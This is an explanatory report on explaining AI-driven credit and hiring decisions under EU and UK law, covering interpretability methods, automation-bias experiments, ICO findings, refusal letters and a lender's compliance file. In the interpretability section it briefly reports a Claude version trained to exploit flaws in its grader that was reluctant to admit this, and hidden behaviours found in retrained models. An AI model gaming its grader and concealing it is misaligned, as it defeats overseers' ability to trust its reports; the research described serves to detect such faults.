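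The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives Cammarata's new interpretation that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. He thinks most of the apparent mixing in language models arises because neurons start responding to related material as they learn. One neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and eventually also detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

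Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About another 7% have two related functions. He calls the audits preliminary and says the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single function. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

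*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, published by Anthropic in November 2026) supports part of this. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated, but in both cases it promotes the name "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also confirmed that facts are spread out, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact.

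If these results hold for other models, researchers can study the model directly, without training a transcoder or dealing with its error nodes. Auditing would also be easier, because two auditors would at least start from the same neurons, whereas two autoencoders trained on the same model may produce different features.

The number of neurons someone would have to read is still a problem. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among certain neurons of a newer Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. According to inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, that left 320 neurons active in each layer for each fragment of text. A CV of 1,000 fragments would therefore produce 320,000 activations per layer. Inneratom-ai also compared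 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

A person can read each part of a system without understanding the whole. Each tree in Lena's credit-scoring ensemble was readable too, but nobody could use the 3,000 answers behind her score. *Media Monitor* reports similar doubts from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

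### Putting activations into words

Some newer tools produce words instead of diagrams. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Using the description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but this test was easier than it sounds because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could undo at best.

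*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the *J-lens*, which lists the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point. The method averages Jacobians over many places in many texts. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the sentence about Dallas, the J-lens would ideally list "Texas". *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version that finds such intermediate steps more reliably, but presents it as an early result.

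Gurnee and colleagues believe that the concepts a model can put into words are a small, privileged set on top of "a much larger volume of automatic processing". If so, the J-lens could miss the influence of parental leave entirely. Marking down a CV doesn't require step-by-step reasoning, so it could happen in the automatic processing, which the lens doesn't cover.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that nobody can stop the progress of AI but people can steer it. Gülen (2025) reports in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* that he wanted the company to be able to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027.

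Researchers have since made real progress. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that studying neurons helped auditors discover hidden behaviours in retrained models. Studying neurons also revealed that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem only to hide it. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude to exploit flaws in the system that graded it. The model was reluctant to admit this when asked, but its features revealed the behaviour.

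The difficult part of the goal is reliability. In these experiments, researchers planted the fault themselves, so a success shows that a method can find a fault but not how many it would miss in an ordinary model. Neurons were also usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues warned that their method would quite probably miss a dangerous computation, so a search that found nothing would be only slightly reassuring. Anthropic also could not identify anything inside the network that explained the Mythos 5 attack.

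2027 is less than a month away, and the published research is still far from the target. AI agents now do some of the work that people did by hand in 2025, which could speed up progress, but faster labelling won't by itself show how much a method misses.

### What an inside view could prove about Marta's rating

Suppose Marta claims that the agency's software discriminated against her for taking parental leave. Each method would support a different finding.

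| Method | What a positive result would show | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the CV | The leave affected the rating | Access through an API |
| Probe | The model represented the leave | The parameters and labelled CVs |
| Intervention | The model used that representation in the rating | The parameters, a direction to remove and random comparisons |
| Attribution graph | One route by which the leave affected the rating | The parameters, a transcoder and hours of expert work for each prompt |

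None of the three internal methods can establish that the parental leave played no part. A company accused of discrimination might defend itself with an attribution graph that has no feature for parental leave. A court should give this evidence little weight, because the graph could be missing that factor along with most of the computation.

A positive result is more useful. If an intervention raises the rating, random changes don't, and the effect recurs across many CVs, the agency has good evidence of a factor that influenced the decision, which is what the ICO's draft guidance calls for. But the agency already had such evidence from editing the CV, which took less work and didn't require access to the model's parameters or depend on a disputed theory about what a direction means.

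Internal methods are most useful for facts that the CV doesn't state, because nobody can edit them directly. Suppose the agency removes names and sex from all applications. The model might still infer that Marta is a woman from a handball club, a part-time contract and the way she writes. The agency could edit these clues one by one, but only if it suspected them. A probe trained to recognise women's CVs would show that the model can make the inference, and removing the direction the probe found would test whether the inference affected the ratings.

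The agency could hardly offer attribution graphs to every applicant. If it rejected 300 people and each graph took two hours, one specialist would need 15 weeks to produce them all, and at Anthropic's success rate only about 75 people would get a satisfying explanation. Even this estimate is optimistic, because CVs are much longer than Anthropic's prompts. The methods therefore suit a developer looking for a fault that affects many people, or an authority investigating such a fault. Applicants would benefit only if the developer or authority found the fault and told them.

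### Why a complete circuit would still not be enough

Even if researchers solved all these problems and could print the entire computation behind Marta's rating, the printout would meet only part of the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It would be perfectly faithful and would contain the procedure actually applied to her data, but the standard also requires an explanation to be concise and intelligible, and a record of every step is neither.

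Somebody would have to shorten the graph, which means leaving out things that mattered. Ameisen and colleagues measured this loss for a prompt about a single acronym, scoring how much of the input to the most important nodes a graph accounts for. The score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27, few enough that a patient reader might just follow the graph. Whoever shortens the graph for Marta's rating would have to choose what to drop, much as a bank chooses a reference applicant for SHAP, and she would need some assurance that the agency had not dropped the parental leave.

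The circuit would also explain only the score of 58, not the agency's cut-off of 65, the recruiter's part in the rejection or any reason why parental leave should count against a nurse. To contest the decision, Marta needs to know that the software would have rated her eight or nine points higher if she had described the same months on her CV as a sabbatical, which the agency can tell her without looking inside the model.

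## Giving explanations to reviewers and affected people

Even an explanation that matches the model exactly may not help the loan officer or applicant who reads it. In experiments with both kinds of reader, explanations often made people more willing to trust a result but no better at noticing when it was wrong.

### Automation bias

Under the AI Act, reviewers should stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on software. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss problems that the system did not flag. A loan officer might refuse Lena because the software links her to a default by someone with the same name, or accept a forged payslip because the software did not flag it.

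The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A bank creates the same obstacle if it lets an officer confirm a refusal with one click but requires a written justification to overturn it.

### Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

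Early results were discouraging. In 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people more about a model could make its mistakes harder to notice. That year, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether right or wrong. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), those explanations did not make decisions more accurate than showing only the system's answer and its confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

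Language models write more persuasive explanations, which increases the risk for readers who cannot check them. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was right about ten of them. When it was right, its answer alone raised people's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, and its answer with a written explanation raised it by 13.4. When it was wrong, the answer alone lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, and the answer with an explanation lowered it by 21.1.

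Wrong advice hardly affected the 153 primary care doctors in the same study, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the doctors' expertise. But the doctors had a much harder task. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Medical students relied on the AI more than the doctors did on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise protects people.

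Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations that argue both for and against a model's answer. They gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them, along with a model's answer, which was wrong half the time. Their figures imply that people who saw only the answer accepted 53% of the wrong ones. Adding an argument for the answer raised this to 58%, while adding arguments for and against it lowered it to 47%. These differences could be due to chance, since each group had only 25 people, but a bank could easily try the idea by showing its officers the best evidence on both sides.

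The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did not clearly improve accuracy. When the model's top diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed that diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning.

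However, radiologists who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation also followed wrong advice only about 31% of the time. The reasoning therefore seems to have helped radiologists accept right answers more than it helped them reject wrong ones. The model was also right slightly more often when it had to reason step by step, but showing radiologists that reasoning still had an advantage after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this.

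Results also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested specialists on tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. But results also varied among specialists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, where explanations raised average accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7% but 20 of the 76 dermatologists got worse.

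*Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the system's output is easier than doing the task alone, which may explain some of these differences. A radiologist can compare each step of the reasoning with the scan. A loan officer can compare "monthly income €1,800" with a payslip, but has nothing to compare "income: minus 20 points" with. The bank should therefore show the document behind each reason.

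### Professionals who could see the bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant for a job or loan from each of 12 pairs. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a generic model that favoured men and Germans.

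The screen used LIME to show how each characteristic counted. In one example, two minus signs appeared next to "Female". The researchers had also warned participants that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair model, that preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. They were as likely to follow the generic model, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Reviewers can therefore pass on a model's bias even if they often reject its recommendations.

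Following either model would have earned most participants more money, so the experiment gave them a reason to set fairness aside, as many workplaces do. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

Reviewers may also choose not to see an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers who could give $10,000 to one of two unemployed borrowers. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% asked for the AI's risk rating but only about 45% asked for its explanation. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to avoid explanations, especially if these might involve race and gender. The difference almost vanished when the researcher removed the demographic details. When participants learned that the AI had penalised women or non-white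 borrowers, they were more likely to override it. A bank should therefore display the reasons by default and should not base officers' pay on repayment alone.

### Human review at 30 employers

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, draws on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and selected candidates. But in the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO concludes that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

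In the ICO's case study, a tool marks job candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button, while successful candidates in the same hiring round get a human judgement.

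Better explanations would not solve this, because the manager never opens the files of the applicants who most need someone to question their scores. The number of applications is a large part of the problem. In an example from the ICO's *Key findings*, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. At five minutes each, reading them all would take one person about 21 weeks.

Many employers did not realise that software was making decisions, so they had not set up the safeguards that UK law requires for such decisions, and they told candidates little about the logic involved. The ICO spoke only to employers that volunteered, and it did not audit them or publish how many had each failing. These employers are probably more careful than most, so practice elsewhere may be worse.

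The ICO lets employers choose between meaningfully reviewing every candidate and openly automating decisions with the required safeguards. The second option is more realistic for a company with 10,000 applications. A rejected candidate would also gain more from honest reasons and a working appeal than from a manager glancing at their application.

### What applicants can do with an explanation

The Financial Conduct Authority tested explanations on people in the position of a loan applicant. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit decisions and asked them to accept or challenge each one. Two decisions were correct and three were wrongful refusals. In the first refusal, the lender had recorded a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In the second, the model's decision was based only on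 debt collection and left out an income of £180,000. In the third, it left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four formats. The first listed all the data available to the model, including data it did not use, with sources and the average for past applicants. The second showed only the factors the model considered, with their importance and direction. The third, a combined format, added sources and averages to those factors, and the fourth also stated the exact decision rule. The table shows how many participants successfully challenged each wrongful refusal, and how many felt confident they could challenge a wrong decision.

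| Format | Wrong data | One factor dominated | Relevant facts ignored | Felt confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Factors considered | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| Combined | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| Combined, with the rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

Explaining the model's logic helped people spot wrong data only slightly, if at all. It also made them more confident and much worse at challenging bad logic. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule may have checked whether the software followed it rather than whether it made sense.

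Every group in the experiment received an explanation, so it does not show that people would do better without one. The researchers also counted a decision as wrong if it differed from their prediction of missed payments, though a real lender might reasonably refuse someone with a debt collection account and a high income. But the list of all available data was the only format that showed which data the model had not used, which may be why it worked best against bad logic. EU data protection law still requires the bank to explain the principles it applied, so a sensible letter would give the reasons and list important data that the software did not use. Belton and colleagues did not test that combination.

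None of their participants had to act on advice. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer tested how well people do this, using a 2023 online game about feeding imaginary animals. Players who received counterfactual explanations did better than players who received none. But players could try again immediately under the same rules, which Jonas could not do with his credit history.

A lender can learn more from its own records. Suppose it sends counterfactual advice to 400 refused applicants, 60 of them make the suggested change and reapply, and it approves 45. The lender should find out why the other 15 were refused despite following its advice. It should also ask some of the 340 who did not reapply whether the advice was unclear or impossible to follow.

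### Organising and measuring the review

For the loan officer, these results suggest the following procedure:

1. Read the file and record a provisional decision before seeing the score.
2. Look at the score, the main reasons, the documents behind them and the best evidence on the other side.
3. Confirm or overturn the result, with the same amount of writing either way and full authority to approve the loan.
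4. Find out later which decisions were mistaken.

The evidence for the first step is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that seeing the AI's advice first made no difference to final accuracy, but among doctors who received written explanations, it raised the share who deferred to the advice by 19 percentage points. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions helped doctors more than late ones. A bank that relies on the officer as a safeguard should still prefer that the officer judge the case before seeing the AI's advice, because this keeps the judgement independent.

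Officers also need written guidance on when to override the software. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for this. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases.

The rate at which officers overturn results is, by itself, a poor measure of how well they review them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that a test must measure both how often people catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone. Suppose the bank prepares 1,000 practice files. In 100 of them, it has planted an error that makes the software's result wrong, such as a default that belongs to another person. Senior staff have confirmed the results in the other 900.

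| | Wrong results overturned | Correct results overturned | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 70 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 8% |
| Officer B | 10 of 100 | 70 of 900 | 8% |

Officer A is a useful safeguard. Officer B overturns wrong results barely more often than correct ones, and readers could not tell this from a report that gave only the 8% figure.

Planted errors mostly test whether officers notice wrong data. To find faulty logic, the bank could ask experienced staff to decide a sample of real applications without seeing the score, and then examine the cases where they disagree with the software. It should also compare the results for different groups of applicants. According to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, the ICO expects employers that automate recruitment decisions to review them for bias every month.

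### A refusal letter, before and after

Suppose Lena's bank uses the ensemble that scored her at 690, ten points short of the cut-off. The bank might write:

> Our advanced scoring system has assessed your application against our lending criteria, and we cannot offer you a loan. The main factors were your credit history, your residential stability and your overall profile. To protect our model, we cannot give further details.

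Most of this is true, but Lena can't tell which entry to check, whether the move would have mattered without the default, or whether anyone read her application. A better letter would put what she needs immediately on the first page:

> We have refused your application for a loan of €10,000. Software made this decision, and no employee has reviewed it. You scored 690 points, and we require 700. You lost 20 points because you both settled a payment default in October 2025 and moved to your present address in April 2026. You would have lost no points for either one alone. The default was an unpaid phone bill that your phone company reported. If this entry or the date of your move is wrong, please tell us, and we will score your application again. You can also ask for a person to review the refusal, and send us anything you want them to consider. The reviewer has the authority to approve the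 loan and will reply within one month. Our contact details are below.

The second page would be for readers who want to check the decision or plan another application:

> The enclosed table lists the information that our software used and where we got it. We also have seven years of records from your current account, but the software did not use them. We ran your application again with one change at a time. You would have scored 710 without the default, and also 710 if you had lived at your address for a year. Both results assume that everything else stays the same. We update our software every year, so we cannot promise you a loan in April 2027. The points show how our software treated your application, but they do not prove that moving made you less likely to repay.

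The sentence about her current account lets Lena argue that seven years of regular payments should have counted, an argument the scoring reasons alone would not suggest. The limits on the second page serve as an explanation card in ordinary language. The bank would keep a third layer, with the full test results and the model version, for the reviewer and the authorities.

Before using the letter, the bank should plant an error in the table of a test copy, give the copy to a few hundred people, and count how many find the error. Asking them whether the letter is clear would be cheaper but less reliable, because in the FCA's experiment the people who felt most confident were not the best at finding mistakes.

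## Meeting the duties when the model is only partly understood

EU and UK law call for explanations that nobody can fully give for a large language model. Lawyers, computer scientists and AI companies have proposed five ways to deal with this: justify the decision instead of the model, rely on tests of the model's behaviour, show the technical detail only to authorities, keep opaque models out of decisions that need reasons, or raise the legal standard as research improves. A lender will usually need more than one.

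### Justifying the decision, not the model

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) distinguishes how people reach decisions from how they justify them. A judge's mood may affect a ruling, but the parties want the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not a record of the judge's brain activity. Górski wants banks to justify refusals in the same way, because customers can rarely do anything with SHAP values or model weights. A bank could not simply cite the score, just as a Polish court that relies on an expert's opinion cannot just say that the expert decided.

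A justification can be reasonable yet unrelated to the actual reason for the refusal. If a bank tells Lena that her rent is too high for the loan, but the software marked her down for moving, she will waste time arguing about her rent. Górski himself cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which opaque risk tools contributed to discrimination against families and officials had no further insight into the results.

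A bank can reduce this danger by holding itself to its stated reason. If it says it rejected Lena because of her rent, it must approve an otherwise identical applicant whose rent is low enough. It can check this by rerunning her application with a lower rent, but it then relies on a test of the model as well as a justification. Justification alone works best when a person has actually decided on grounds independent of the model. In the *Loomis* case, American courts accepted the secrecy of the COMPAS risk score partly because the sentence had a separate rationale.

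### Testing behaviour instead of explaining it

In 2017 the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that a right to an explanation was probably the wrong remedy for harmful algorithms. Most people lack the time and expertise to use explanations, and one person's explanation cannot show that a system treats a whole group worse. Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties on organisations, such as impact assessments and certification. Other scholars were still arguing about whether the right existed. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Selbst and Powles thought this question was badly framed, because the GDPR's rights together required explanations in practice.

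Tests by group can find discrimination that individual explanations miss, and monitoring can find faults that appear after release. Suppose 500 loans reach their first anniversary each month and the lender expects 20 of them (4%) to be in default. Chance alone produces a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 4.4 loans. If the lender investigates whenever it counts 29 or more defaults, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of months.

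Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and they can miss rare faults. If a lender checks 300 applications and finds no error, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. With 50,000 applications a year, there could still be almost 500 errors a year. Lena also can't learn from group figures why the bank refused her. BEUC adds that the prospect of having to explain decisions deters companies from using discriminatory criteria.

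The best answer to these objections is to run tests on the person's own application too. The Hamburg agency learned far more about Marta's rating by changing her CV than by asking the model for its reasons. Behavioural evidence from such tests supplies the content of an explanation rather than replacing it.

Explanations also need to be tested for differences between groups of people. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to measure whether a language model gives some groups shorter, more negative or less specific explanations. An outside auditor can use it without access to the model.

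### Showing the detail only to authorities

The AI Act gives authorities much more information than it gives the public. Under Article 74(13), a market surveillance authority can obtain a high-risk system's source code if it needs the code to check compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. EU data protection law lets a company submit disputed trade secrets to an authority or court in confidence.

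This division makes sense because experts can use material that an applicant could not understand. Some courts have also limited what companies must tell the person affected. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in 2023 that a company had to disclose only the overall weights of its factors, not their weights in the individual case. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment has since made that position hard to defend.

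But the applicant then depends on an authority that may lack the time or skill to check carefully. The City of Vienna wrongly decided that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had disclosed enough. Even without secrecy, a company cannot hand over reasons it doesn't know. Supporters can answer that an authority with access to the model can run tests that no applicant could. The short account for the applicant could then say who tested the system, when, and what they found.

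### Keeping opaque models out

Cynthia Rudin's proposal to ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions has some support in EU case law. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), the CJEU ruled out self-learning systems for screening air passengers. One reason was that it might be impossible to tell why an opaque program had flagged a passenger, which could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court.

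Such a ban would be too broad for work with documents, since a points table cannot process a bank statement. It might also replace the model with employees who are slower and less consistent, and whose reasons may be hard to verify. In credit scoring, at least, a readable model is usually almost as accurate as a more complex one. Research cited by Górski found that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough.

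Supporters of a ban could accept an opaque model that only extracts facts, if the applicant can check each fact and a readable model makes the decision.

### Raising the standard as research improves

In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for much more interpretability research and light rules requiring companies to disclose how they use it. On this view, a strict standard today would either block useful systems or encourage companies to invent explanations. Better research could also improve models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) gives the example of induction heads, parts of a language model that help it learn from patterns in its prompt. Their discovery influenced the design of Mamba, a newer type of model.

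That does not help someone refused a loan this year. It also gives developers a reason not to look for explanations, because they can then say that none is available. Regulators could avoid this by setting a minimum now and a condition for raising it. They might require tests on individual cases immediately, and add examinations of the model's internals once these can find, say, 95 of 100 faults that outside auditors have planted, which might take years.

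### Which routes the law permits

How to meet these duties depends partly on how strictly the AI Act is read. BEUC reads Article 86 strictly and would consider new legislation if guidelines did not secure that reading. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* reads Article 13 as requiring explanations good enough for people to contest decisions. The Act's text supports Górski's objection that Articles 13 and 14 concern what a provider owes a deployer, not what a deployer such as a bank owes its customers.

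Górski also thinks Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring at all, because Article 18(8) of the consumer credit directive already provides an explanation. The words "to the extent" in Article 86(3) make this hard to accept. He still wants a broad legal justification, but he bases it on the directive.

| Route | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Justify the decision | Fits the wording of Article 86, but falls short of the GDPR and the credit directive if it omits what the software did | Arguably fits "information about decisions" in Article 22C, but not the ICO's draft guidance |
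| Test behaviour | Group results help with Article 13; tests on the person's own case may satisfy the GDPR | Tests on the person's own case fit the ICO's "factors that have influenced" a decision |
| Detail for authorities only | Allowed for trade secrets, but the person still needs an explanation | A company can protect secrets, but must still give the person information |
| No opaque models | Always allowed, and in effect required for solely automated decisions that the company cannot explain | Always allowed, and in effect required by the ICO's draft if the company cannot identify the factors |
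| Rising standard | Article 8 ties the requirements for high-risk systems to the state of the art; the GDPR's right to an explanation has no such limit | The government's principle depends on the state of the art; Article 22C does not |

Testing the person's own application therefore has the widest legal support. A company that cannot produce adequate reasons even with this method can issue a solely automated refusal only if it changes the system.

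### A file for one lender

Suppose a lender in Dublin offers loans online in Ireland and the UK. A rented language model extracts 12 fields, such as monthly income and rent, from each applicant's bank statements. The lender built a tree ensemble that turns these fields into a score, and software refuses anyone who scores below 700. Under the AI Act, the lender is both provider and deployer. Its duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 at the earliest, but data protection law in both countries already gives applicants rights.

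Ireland had not published its law implementing the credit directive by 1 July, according to Ogier's *CCD II* (2026). Cyprus News Agency's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* lists Ireland among 23 states that received formal notice for failing to report full implementation. The lender therefore writes its file to follow the directive's wording and has a lawyer compare it with the Irish law.

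The Department of Enterprise's *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) names the Central Bank of Ireland as the AI Act's market surveillance authority for regulated financial services. The Irish Computer Society's *Ireland's New Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) lists proposed powers to prohibit an AI system or have it withdrawn, so the lender needs a plan for operating without its AI system.

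No law sets the pass marks below. They illustrate what a lender might choose before it runs the tests.

| Duty | Document | Test and pass mark | Who signs | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document the design (AI Act, Article 11) | Technical file | The ensemble's ranking score on last year's borrowers is at least 0.003 above that of the best readable model | Head of modelling | How the language model turns text into fields |
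| Use accurate data (GDPR, UK GDPR, credit directive) | Extraction report | People fill in the fields for 2,000 applications; the model agrees on at least 99% of entries per field, and 98% in every group | Head of data | Why it misreads a particular statement |
| Keep out sensitive data (credit directive; UK GDPR, Article 22B) | Filtering record | Replacing payments to clinics, churches and unions in 500 statements changes the fields no more often than a rerun does | Head of data | Whether other payments reveal the same facts |
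| Keep records (AI Act, Article 12; ICO draft) | Log specification | Engineers reproduce 200 out of 200 past scores from the stored fields | Head of engineering | What happened inside the language model |
| Help staff interpret scores (AI Act, Article 13) | Staff manual | Default rates in each score band are within one percentage point of the forecast | Head of lending | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |
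| Offer human review (GDPR, Article 22; UK GDPR, Article 22C) | Review procedure | Reviewers overturn at least 70 of 100 planted wrong refusals and at most 5% of correct ones | Head of lending | How they handle errors that nobody planted |
| Explain refusals (GDPR, credit directive; UK GDPR, Article 22C) | Letter template and test record | In 95% of 500 refusals, single factors and pairs explain the score to within 10 points | Head of customer service | Why these factors go together with default |
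| Assess effects on rights (GDPR, Article 35; AI Act, Article 27) | Impact assessments | Changing the names on 1,000 sets of statements moves the average score by at most two points | Board risk committee | Every indirect route by which sex or origin could matter |
| Control the supplier (AI Act, Article 25; contract) | Contract and model documentation | Every new model version passes all extraction tests before use | General counsel | The supplier's reasons for its training choices |
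| Monitor after release (AI Act, Article 72) | Monthly report | Defaults stay within two standard deviations of the forecast | Chief risk officer | The cause of any change, until someone finds it |

The lender's data protection officer advises on the file but does not sign any of it, because the GDPR protects the officer from conflicts of interest. Ogier expects the credit directive to make lenders pay more attention to audit rights over outsourced technology. This lender needs those rights to get notice of new model versions.

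Even if the model gets each of the 12 fields right 99% of the time, about one application in nine could contain a mistake. The lender therefore shows refused applicants all the fields and adds: "A language model read your bank statements. We test how often it makes mistakes, but we cannot tell you why it misread a particular entry. Please check the table and tell us if anything is wrong."

### One item fails

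Before release, the lender runs the explanation test on 500 past applications that the new system would refuse. It starts with a reference applicant who scores 760. For each refused applicant, a program puts that person's 12 values into the reference application one at a time, then in all 66 possible pairs. Including the two complete applications, this takes 80 model runs per person.

Conor scores 640, which is 120 points below the reference. His single factors account for 60 of the missing points and the pairs for another 20. The remaining 40 come from combinations of three or more fields, so a letter that listed every factor and every pair would still leave a third of the gap unexplained. The remainder is within the ten-point limit for 390 of the 500 applicants, or 78%, which is below the pass mark of 95%.

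The lender considers three responses:

- *Simplify the model.* It could replace the ensemble with an additive model that allows terms for pairs but no larger combinations. Measured on the model's own points scale, the remainder would then be zero for everybody. The ranking score falls from 0.812 to 0.808. At the same approval rate, the lender expects 612 defaults a year instead of 600, and with an average loss of €3,000 the change would cost €36,000 a year.
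- *Add human decision-making.* If the lender refuses 30,000 people a year, 22% of them, or 6,600, would need a decision by an officer. At 20 minutes each, that is 2,200 hours of work. An officer who relied on the score would have the same 40 unexplained points, and in Ireland the credit directive would still require an explanation of how the automated processing affected the decision. The officer would have to decide from the file without the score.
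- *Withdraw the system.* The lender could go back to its old points table and lose the benefit of the new one.

It chooses the additive model, because €36,000 is less than the officers would cost and every applicant gets a complete account of the score. It then repeats the other tests, since the new model refuses different people, and keeps the failed result in the file so that an authority can see why the design changed.

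Simplifying the scoring model would not have helped if the extraction test had failed. Suppose the language model gets the income field right for only 94% of applicants with several employers. If they make up 4,000 of the lender's 50,000 applications a year, employees could enter these applicants' incomes by hand in about 330 hours, at five minutes each. The software could still score the corrected fields. But if the errors affected many kinds of applicant and the lender could not predict whose statements the model would misread, the lender should withdraw the language model and ask applicants to enter the figures themselves, with supporting documents.
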